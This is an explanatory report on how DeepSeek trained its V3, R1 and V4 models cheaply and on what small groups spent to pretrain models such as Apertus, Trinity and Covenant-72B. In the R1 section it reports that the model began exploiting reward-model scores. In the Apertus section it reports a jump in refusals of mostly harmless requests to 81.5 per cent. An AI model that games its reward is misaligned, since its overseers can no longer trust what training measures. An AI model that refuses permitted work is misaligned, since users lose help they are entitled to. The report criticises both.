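DeepSeek has a better defence against the charge of copying when it comes to reasoning. R1-Zero was trained without example solutions to imitate, yet its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. OpenAI also hid o1's full chains of reasoning from users, so there was less to copy. The base model may already have had some reasoning ability, because *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model's pretraining text included a significant volume of worked reasoning. But other groups could get that text from the web too.

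The public evidence doesn't settle whether DeepSeek broke OpenAI's rules, but it makes it unlikely that R1's reasoning was mostly copied from o1. For a group planning its own budget, accidentally training on other models' outputs is more relevant than doing so deliberately. Anyone who crawls the web today gets some text generated by the large labs' models for free, and this probably lowered DeepSeek's costs a little.

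### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

According to The Decoder, DeepSeek kept V3's architecture for R1, V3.1 and V3.2, and replaced it only with V4. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the new model's design in detail but doesn't repeat the V3 report's table of training costs. Its account of training doesn't give the number of chips, the GPU-hours or the cost in dollars.

Outsiders can still estimate the size of the runs. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. That takes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek got as much computation from each GPU-hour as it did with V3, pretraining the two models took about 9.9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $20 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

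The real figure is probably higher. V3 trained without a rollback, but V4 had loss spikes that recurred even after the team returned to earlier checkpoints. One of the fixes slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was on. Post-training also grew, because DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one.

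The team has grown too. *DeepSeek-V4* lists about 270 people in research and engineering and nearly 50 in business and compliance, compared with fewer than 200 names in all on the R1 paper. Asterisks mark ten of the researchers and engineers as having left. All 18 of R1's core contributors are listed, and only two of them, Daya Guo and Haowei Zhang, have an asterisk.

DeepSeek has changed most in how it is funded. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reports that it took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of over $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that Liang put in a controlling share himself. The largest outside backers were the battery maker CATL and Tencent, the owner of WeChat.

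A second round followed in October, which The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts at nearly $16 billion. According to details relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money, up from 2 per cent in June. DeepSeek doubled its target partway through, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly as protection in case the AI boom collapses. Company records from November, described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, confirm several of the investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom.

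The two rounds total about $23 billion, nearly 4,000 times the cost in the V3 and R1 tables. Most of that money isn't for any one model, and some will pay for serving users. Still, DeepSeek, which people cite as proof that frontier AI is cheap, decided it needed tens of billions of dollars to continue.

DeepSeek may struggle to spend the money on chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article, that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on chips from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, by 2028 or even 2027. DeepSeek released versions of its core software for Huawei's Ascend chips at the end of September.

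Running a finished model on Ascend chips is easier than training one. According to a Shenzhen government statement reported in James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026), a team led by Huawei, not DeepSeek, has post-trained the largest V4 model on 1,000 Ascend chips. Pretraining on Ascend would be a much bigger test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report, based on unnamed industry sources, that DeepSeek will train its next model on Ascend chips. If it does, a price in H800 hours will no longer reflect what its models cost.

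## The techniques that let DeepSeek train with fewer operations and weaker chips

DeepSeek-V3 was cheap to train mainly because it uses only 5.5 per cent of its parameters on each token. Eight-bit arithmetic sped up the calculations on each chip, and careful scheduling kept the chips busy despite the slow links between H800s. Latent attention did less for pretraining because it saves memory when generating text, which matters most in reinforcement learning and when serving users. For R1, DeepSeek used GRPO, which needs one fewer large network than the usual reinforcement learning method.

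### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters, and in a dense model every token passes through all of them. V3 has 61 layers. In 58 of them, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, the experts. Every token goes through one shared expert, and a router selects 8 of the other 256. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the selection:

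1. Inside the model, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, and each expert has a learned list of the same length. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their total to get weights, and combines the experts' outputs in those proportions. It then adds the output of the shared expert.

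Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or 44.04 million parameters. The totals are therefore

all experts: 44.04 million × 257 × 58 = 656 billion

experts used per token: 44.04 million × 9 × 58 = 23 billion

Another 14 billion or so parameters, mostly in attention, process every token. That gives 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active.

By the 6N rule, V3 needs 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 4.0 × 10¹², or 18 times as much. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the dense model would take 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, training it would take 48 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million.

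This comparison probably overstates V3's advantage, because a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real dense model, is a fairer comparison. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives 250 billion FLOP per token for V3, including attention, and 2,448 billion for Llama. DeepSeek found V3's base model stronger overall than Llama's, even though it used about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. Better training data may explain part of that result.

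Besides needing more memory and network traffic, a mixture of experts can waste chips if its router sends most tokens to a few experts, because some chips are overloaded while others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, the software adjusts the correction by 0.001, down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The correction affects only which experts the router selects, not how their outputs are weighted.

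### Eight-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for the large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training. Its papers don't report how much this sped up the whole run.

DeepSeek kept the embeddings, the output layer, the router, attention and the steps that normalise values between layers at 16 or 32 bits. Some of these are sensitive to rounding errors, and others take so little computation that extra precision adds almost nothing to the total. The main copy of the weights also stayed at 32 bits, because each training step changes a weight by a tiny amount and rounding to 8 bits would erase most of those changes.

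An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so the software has to rescale the data to fit. If one scale covers a whole matrix, a single very large value pushes the other values towards zero. DeepSeek therefore used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and for every 128-by-128 block of weights.

The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, keeping only about 14 bits. In a DeepSeek test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. To limit this error, V3's training software moves the running total to a 32-bit register after every 128 products.

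Before the final run, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, using about a trillion tokens for each run. The losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent. If the larger model had 21 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V2, its two runs took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 8 per cent of the compute used to pretrain V3, and the published total does not include it.

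### Keeping chips busy despite slow links

To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between GPUs in the same machine from 900 gigabytes a second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Links between machines are slower still, at about 50 gigabytes a second per GPU.

V3 depends heavily on both kinds of link. Each layer's experts are spread over 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens constantly move between machines. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as calculation. If the GPUs had done one after the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting.

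DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches of text, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While the chips calculate on one batch, the network moves data for the other, so nearly all communication happens during computation. But 20 of each H800's 132 processing units handle data transfers instead of arithmetic, and the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the two-directional part of the schedule later turned out to be unnecessary.

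DeepSeek also reduced the data sent between machines. A token's eight experts could be on eight different machines, requiring eight transfers over the slow network. V3's router limits each token to experts on at most four machines. The software sends the token once to each machine, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right GPUs. Sending tokens to the experts in 8-bit form halves the data again, although the results come back in 16 bits.

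These methods are useful on H100s too, since H100 clusters often have the same kind of network between machines.

### Latent attention and faster generation

When a model writes text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, in a store called the KV cache. Keys and values are lists of numbers that the attention step uses, and storing them saves recalculating them for each new token. V3 has 128 attention heads, each of which captures different relations between tokens. With standard attention, each head would need a 128-number key and a 128-number value per token, for a total of 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

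Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one list of 512 numbers. Learned matrices expand the list when the model uses the keys and values. A separate list of 64 numbers records the token's position. V3 therefore stores 576 numbers instead of 32,768, which is 57 times fewer.

Few recent models use standard attention, so V3 saves less memory against them than against standard attention. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with two models that save memory by letting several attention heads share keys and values. V3 needs 70 kilobytes of memory per token, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B needs 328, and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, V3 needs 9 gigabytes and Llama needs 66, which is most of the memory on an 80-gigabyte chip.

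In reinforcement learning, the model writes millions of long answers, and a smaller cache lets each chip work on more of them at a time. Pretraining doesn't need this cache because the model processes a whole passage at once.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after the next one. During generation, a small extra module predicts that token and the main model checks it, accepting between 80 and 90 per cent of the predictions. This makes generation 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek used this method to speed up R1's reinforcement learning.

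### GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for reinforcement learning on language models, trains a second network, called the value model, that is usually about as large as the language model. The value model predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn, and PPO reinforces answers that do better than predicted.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), needs no value model. It generates several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average:

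Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers, std is the standard deviation and Aᵢ is the advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm reinforces the answer.

Suppose the problem is to add up the first 20 odd numbers, and the model's four answers are 400, 380, 420 and 210. Only 400 is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

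Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73

Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

The algorithm then makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the algorithm has no difference to learn from. A team therefore needs problems that its model solves some of the time.

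To keep training stable, the algorithm caps how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and adds a small penalty for moving far from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a value model the size of V3 would need 10.7 terabytes of memory. That would fill 134 H800s, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on only 512. Value models also work poorly for long reasoning because the model being trained may later revise or reject what it wrote, which makes the final result hard to predict from an unfinished answer.

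GRPO doesn't necessarily produce better models than PPO, but it is cheaper and needs less tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two on maths problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after tuning. In the original 2024 work, reinforcement learning with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on four maths benchmarks by 4 to 6 points.

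### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model. Simple rules rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. A program checked maths answers against the known result and ran code against test cases. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to score reasoning because the model could learn to exploit the network's mistakes. The maths set had only 26,000 questions and excluded proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

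R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese and its answers were hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages:

1. **First examples.** The team collected thousands of readable worked solutions and trained the base model on them. Many came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, used V3 to rewrite them and had people check the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** This stage used GRPO again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
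3. **A larger set of examples.** The model from stage 2 answered many questions several times, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning on all tasks.** Rules still scored reasoning, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the reward models' preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit them if training went on longer.

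The table shows scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Codeforces is a rating for competitive programming, and ArenaHard uses another model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Codeforces | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 1,444 | 53.6 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 1,534 | 77.0 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 1,687 | 73.2 |
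| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 1,746 | 75.6 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 2,029 | 92.3 |

The extra training stages mostly made the model more useful and better at programming. R1 beat R1-Zero by only 1.9 points on AIME, and it did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.8) and on a Chinese maths olympiad (78.8 against 88.1). A group that only needs a maths solver might reasonably skip the extra stages and use R1-Zero.

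The ArenaHard gain in stage 4 probably overstates the improvement, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on judgements it collected from V3 using ArenaHard's own prompt format. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the coding gains in this stage as marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

### What a small group can copy

| Technique | Main saving | Difficulty for a small group |
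|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No value model | Low |
| Latent attention | KV cache 5 to 7 times smaller than in Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 405B | Low to moderate |
| Mixture of experts | About a tenth of the arithmetic per token of Llama 3.1 405B | Moderate on one machine, high across many |
| 8-bit training | Up to twice the speed in matrix multiplication | Moderate with published code, high without it |
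| Overlapping communication | Avoids waiting for up to half the time | High |

GRPO is the easiest of these techniques to adopt. The formula takes a few lines of code, and open-source training libraries include it. Latent attention is also practical because DeepSeek has published working model code. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) describes a way to add latent attention to existing models, so a group doesn't have to pretrain a new one.

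DeepSeek has released two of its main components, DeepGEMM for 8-bit training and DeepEP for communication between experts. A small team can use them, but it still has to build them into its own training software and find the errors that appear only at scale. DeepSeek wrote its training framework from scratch and used low-level GPU instructions to control how data moves through the chip. Few university groups have engineers who can do that. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remove some of the work because they directly support separate scaling factors for small groups of numbers.

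A group that trains on one or two machines can skip most of DeepSeek's work on communication between chips and still benefit from a mixture of experts. It should test 8-bit training on a small model first, as DeepSeek did.

Other large developers use several of these techniques. Moonshot's Kimi K2 combines latent attention with a mixture of experts much like V3's, and Alibaba used GRPO for Qwen3. Meta switched from dense models to mixtures of experts with Llama 4, though not necessarily because of DeepSeek, since Google had published research on large mixtures of experts years earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose whether they use latent attention or GRPO for their best models.

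### What the 2025 and 2026 models changed

DeepSeek has since worked mostly on long texts, where attention becomes the largest part of the computation. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model's architecture differs from that of the last version of V3.1 only in its use of sparse attention. A small component called an indexer scores all earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek added sparse attention to the existing model through further training.

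V4 replaced latent attention with two kinds of compressed attention in alternating layers. One merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, then selects the most relevant merged entries to attend to, up to 1,024 in V4-Pro. The other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the merged entries. A text of a million tokens leaves about 250,000 merged entries in the first kind of layer and 7,800 in the second. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per generated token and 10 per cent of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

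The mixture of experts also became sparser, with V4-Pro using about 3 per cent of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. DeepSeek dropped the four-machine limit on routing and found a finer-grained way to overlap communication with calculation. When running a finished model, the new overlap method was 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as methods without overlap. DeepSeek has published its code for Nvidia chips. V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits, which saves memory but doesn't speed up calculation on current chips.

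Larger mixtures of experts were harder to train. DeepSeek traced V4's loss spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. DeepSeek limited those values, and when a spike occurred, it temporarily used a slightly older copy of the model's parameters to select experts. Both fixes worked, but DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why.

DeepSeek still trains V4's specialist models with GRPO, but it dropped the final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. It combines the specialists by training a single model, which writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists assign to them.

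The published account covers the April 2026 preview versions. DeepSeek (2026) lists a general release of V4-Pro in August and a new V4.1-Flash in September. These later versions may differ from the previews.

The smaller preview model, V4-Flash, gives a rough measure of progress since V3. In DeepSeek's own testing before post-training, it beat V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third as many active parameters. It scored 68.3 against 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but lost on the programming test BigCodeBench, 56.8 to 63.9. Pretraining V4-Flash took only about a quarter less compute than V3, because DeepSeek used more than twice as many tokens. The new design and better data therefore greatly reduced the compute needed to run the model but only somewhat reduced the compute needed to train it.

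## Training a model from scratch on a small budget

DeepSeek's published methods make pretraining cheaper, but a small group that only wants the best model it can afford should usually start from an already pretrained model. Trinity Large Preview, which a start-up and two partner companies trained from scratch, scored 63.3 per cent in early 2026 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI reports 62.1 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made a year earlier by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs. The comparison is slightly unfair to Trinity, which had little post-training. But DeepSeek's model took less than a hundredth of the compute, excluding the compute used to train Qwen2.5 and R1.

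Pretraining from scratch makes sense for a group that has to know what data its model was trained on, wants to study the training process, or can't accept the licence on another company's model. It is harder to justify if the only goal is to support a neglected language.

### Reasons to pretrain

A downloaded model usually comes without its training data, and nobody can remove a text from the model afterwards. The Swiss project Apertus, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), trained its models only on openly available data. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says the team honoured website owners' requests not to be crawled, even for pages that others had collected before the request. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says corporate customers often want to know where the data came from, what licence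 covers it and which country's rules apply.

Researchers who control the whole run can also save copies of the model during training to look for the point where a behaviour appears, or change one ingredient and train again, which is affordable at small sizes. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used about 7,000 models with 30 to 100 million parameters, most of which took under two GPU-hours each. It then tested the best mixtures on billion-parameter models, which took 233 GPU-hours each, or about $640 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. The whole project took about 51,000 GPU-hours ($140,000), a third of which went to preliminary work and failed jobs.

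In *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, Rao (2026) argues that academics with specialised texts should pretrain small models on their own data, because their datasets are too small to train a large model and general models often lack expertise in fields such as medicine.

The evidence for training from scratch to serve a particular language is mixed. Bilingual speakers rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, on a scale from 0 to 100. Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77.1, EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5 and Ministral 3 8B scored zero. But Apertus 1.0 8B had scored only 51.8, and Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to targeted post-training, which a team could also apply to someone else's model. The SEA-LION project, for example, adapted Meta's Llama for South-East Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, SEA-LION's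 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 GPU-hours. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that costs roughly $210,000, compared with $16 million for the 6 million GPU-hours used to train the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

Some governments want a model that no foreign company controls. In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) argue that Brazil and Mexico need models that public bodies can audit and adapt to local law and languages, not models that match the frontier. They estimate that training such a model on H100s would cost $8 million to $14 million. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes each chip works about three times as fast as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3.

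Even a model trained from scratch may depend on other companies' models. For post-training, the Apertus team generated worked solutions with models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Google and MiniMax. Arcee, the start-up behind Trinity, also used answers from stronger models. These groups own their weights, but they would have needed another source of examples if the other developers had stopped releasing models.

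### Seven documented runs

Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, makes the Olmo models. Volunteers and companies trained the Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 models over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The FLOP figures below are calculated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Started from | Chips | Days | Tokens | FLOP | Stated cost | People |
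|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Scratch | 1,024 H100s | 56, then 21 on 224 GPUs | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2.75 million, without the last 21 days | – |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Scratch | Up to 4,096 GH200s | About 90 | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | None (granted machine time) | – |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Apertus 1.0 | 2,048 GH200s | 36 of running time | 2 trillion more | 8.4 × 10²³ | – | 23 core members, over 90 others |
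| Trinity Large | Scratch | 2,048 B300s | – | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | – | About 65, at three companies |
| Covenant-72B | Scratch | About 135 B200s at a time | About 80 (calculated) | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | – | 9 authors, at least 70 participants |
| INTELLECT-1 10B | Scratch | Up to 112 H100s | – | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | – | – |
| Llama-SEA-LION v3 70B | **Meta's Llama** | 64 H200s and 128 H100s | 8 and 21 (calculated) | 0.2 trillion more | 8.4 × 10²² | – | – |

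All seven runs together used about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth of 10²⁶.

Even Olmo's unusually complete price omits some reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data. *Buy versus Build* gives $2.75 million for Olmo 3.1, but *Olmo 3* reports that figure for the original release. Olmo 3.1's 21 extra days of reinforcement learning add about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same $2 an hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final runs of the whole Olmo 3 series, and another 4.9 million hours on AMD MI250X chips to generate data. By peak speed, those AMD hours equal between 1 and 2 million H100-hours, depending on whether each hour refers to a whole card or to one of its two processors. Generating the data may therefore have taken as much computing as training the models.

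The next table compares the models only with open models, because most of the evaluations did not include the best closed ones, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in long texts, and MMMU tests whether it can answer questions about images.

| Model | Test | Score | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large Preview | GPQA Diamond | 63.3 | DeepSeek-R1: 71.5 | Sirovatka and colleagues; Epoch AI |
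| Apertus 1.5 8B, with reasoning | MMMU | 52.2 | Qwen3-VL 8B: 53.9 | Xu and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, base model | RULER, 64,000 tokens | 71.9 | Gemma 3 12B: 85.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B, base model | RULER, 64,000 tokens | 76.3 | Gemma 3 12B: 85.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B | MMLU | 67.1 | Llama 2 70B: 65.6 | Lidin and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-1 | MMLU | 32.7 | Llama 2 7B: 41.7 | Lidin and colleagues |

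DeepSeek released R1 a year before Trinity, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, where each question has four possible answers.

### A university run: Apertus

The team trained both generations on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-generation GPU with a CPU. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of time on the machine, so the project did not have to raise the $16 million it would have cost to rent chips for the 70-billion-parameter run.

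Alps was built for many kinds of science, and the long run exposed faults that shorter jobs had not. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe several:

- Training speed varied widely because other projects were using the same disks. Moving the training data to solid-state storage made it much steadier.
- A bug in the Linux kernel often crashed machines during long jobs. Developers had fixed it in 2022, but the version running on Alps still had it.
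- The software that compiles code for the GPUs crashed at random, and with thousands of chips a crash at start-up was almost certain.
- Checking websites' current crawling rules created so much traffic that internet providers took it for an attack.

Engineers from CSCS, Nvidia and HPE, which built the machine, worked on these problems. After the repairs, each chip processed about 723 tokens a second, which is 31 per cent utilisation. A university group with only machine learning researchers would have struggled to reach that speed.

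Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, continued from those models and added images and sound. Small tests had favoured a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) twice as high as in version 1.0. The team used it for the first full run of the 8-billion-parameter model, and the model got worse at text. The launch scripts had also missed the best English web pages, the mathematics and the code, because parts of the training text were in researchers' personal folders and there was no complete list. The text loss eventually recovered but the test scores did not, so the team discarded the run and started again with the old learning rate and the full data.

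For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team tested learning rates on the model itself. It took a copy of Apertus 1.0 saved before the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls, and continued training on the same data at different rates. After a few tens of billions of tokens, the team could choose a rate. It was twice the old one, an increase that had failed on the smaller model. A test with 50 billion tokens takes about 2.5 per cent of the main run's compute, far less than a failed run would waste.

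Training had three main stages. The models trained first on text alongside separate images and recordings, then on images and recordings paired with text. In the final stage, the learning rate fell. The 8-billion-parameter model lost about two points on general text tests in the first stage, and the larger model lost less. The smaller model regained those points in the second stage.

The larger model's three stages took 101 separate jobs. For two weeks another project needed all of Alps, so Apertus could train only at night and at weekends. Restarts, saving checkpoints and stalls also took time. Training on the 2 trillion tokens took 1.5 million GPU-hours, which works out at 16 per cent of the chips' nominal peak. A power limit on Alps puts that peak out of reach, but a planner who had assumed 40 per cent would still have run out of time. The run ended before the model had seen all the image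 and sound data, because the next Apertus project needed the machines. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason the larger model is hardly better with images than the smaller one.

Automatic clean-up rules also deleted part of the prepared data halfway through the project. The team could rebuild this data because they had kept the script for every dataset.

During post-training, fine-tuning on short conversations badly damaged the models' ability to find facts in long texts, and the team had to add a stage to restore it. Later training made the models refuse too many requests. The smaller model's refusal rate on a set of difficult but mostly harmless requests rose from 3.6 to 81.5 per cent. An assistant should refuse some of those requests, but an increase this large is a serious defect.

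The logged pretraining runs used about 2 million of the project's 9 million allocated GPU-hours. The rest covers post-training, tests, failed work and idle time. A team that requested only the hours for the final run would have received less than a quarter of this allocation. The team released the weights, earlier checkpoints, code, data scripts and tests, mostly under a licence that allows commercial use.

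### A start-up run: Trinity Large

Arcee first trained two smaller models, partly to release as usable open models and partly to test the data, the software and most of the design for Trinity Large. Trinity Nano has 1 billion active parameters and Trinity Mini has 3 billion. Arcee trained each on 10 trillion tokens, using up to 512 H200s. Together they took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 18 per cent of what Trinity Large needed.

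Trinity Large is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, supplied a mix of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion of them. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, mainly by having a model rewrite good web pages, for instance as questions and answers. The share of code, mathematics and science rose over three phases of training. Arcee had to finalize the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, before the multilingual data was ready, so it splits Chinese and Japanese less efficiently than DeepSeek's tokenizer does.

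Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and trains models, ran the cluster of 2,048 B300s. The training computation would take about 10 days on that cluster at 30 per cent utilisation, or 30 days at 10 per cent. At the November 2026 price of $10.85 per GPU-hour, it would cost between $5 million and $16 million.

The first attempts failed. Training looked healthy for a while, then the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts until others became useless, and the loss stopped falling. Lowering the learning rate and two other small changes only delayed the collapse. With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once:

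1. It replaced the method for balancing work between experts with one that makes smaller corrections as the loads even out.
2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main calculations.
3. It added a penalty for very large output values.
4. It added a small penalty for uneven use of experts within a passage.
5. It replaced the experts with ordinary dense networks in the first six layers instead of the first three.
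6. It stopped the model from attending across unrelated documents packed into the same passage.

The run then stayed stable to the end. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to find out which changes mattered, so another group would have to copy all six or test them itself. One of the six, the output penalty, had no effect at first because a bug set it to zero. The team added it partway through, as the open project Marin had done in an earlier run, and had to make it a hundred times weaker than planned to avoid destabilizing the model.

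The published loss curve has no spikes, but it shows only the successful run. The balancing problem hadn't appeared in the two smaller models, perhaps because they had half as many experts per layer and used a larger share of them for each token.

The B300s were also new and often failed until their makers improved the firmware. Arcee set an alarm to go off if no training step finished within three minutes, and kept spare machines ready.

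Pretraining took most of the cluster time. The team had time for only light fine-tuning and a short stage of reinforcement learning, so it called the released model a preview. Trinity scored 24.4 per cent on the 2025 AIME maths competition, while R1 had scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 one. The pretrained base model was much more competitive, scoring close to Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5, which has about two and a half times as many active parameters. Arcee released the weights, so others can do more post-training.

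### Training across scattered sites

Groups that can't get one large cluster may be able to combine several small ones. Ordinary training makes this difficult because all the chips exchange results after every step, and one fault can stop them all. *Agora* (2026) cites Meta's run for Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges rare. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a later Google team, sets out the procedure:

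1. Each site gets a full copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, with an ordinary training algorithm.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

where M is the number of sites, θ_start is the shared set of parameters and θ_m is what site m ended up with.

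5. A second algorithm uses Δ to update the shared model. It also keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies.
6. Every site takes the updated model and starts the next round.

Covenant-72B, the largest such run as of March 2026, is the clearest example of the saving. Its 72 billion parameters take up 144 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Each site trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then exchanged its parameter changes with the other sites. Lidin and colleagues also compressed these changes. Out of every 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. It saved the rest and added them to its changes in the next round.

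| Method | Upload per site in 20 minutes | Average speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step, 16-bit | 4,320 gigabytes | 29,000 megabits a second |
| DiLoCo, 16-bit | 144 gigabytes | 960 megabits a second |
| DiLoCo with compression | 2 gigabytes | 13 megabits a second |

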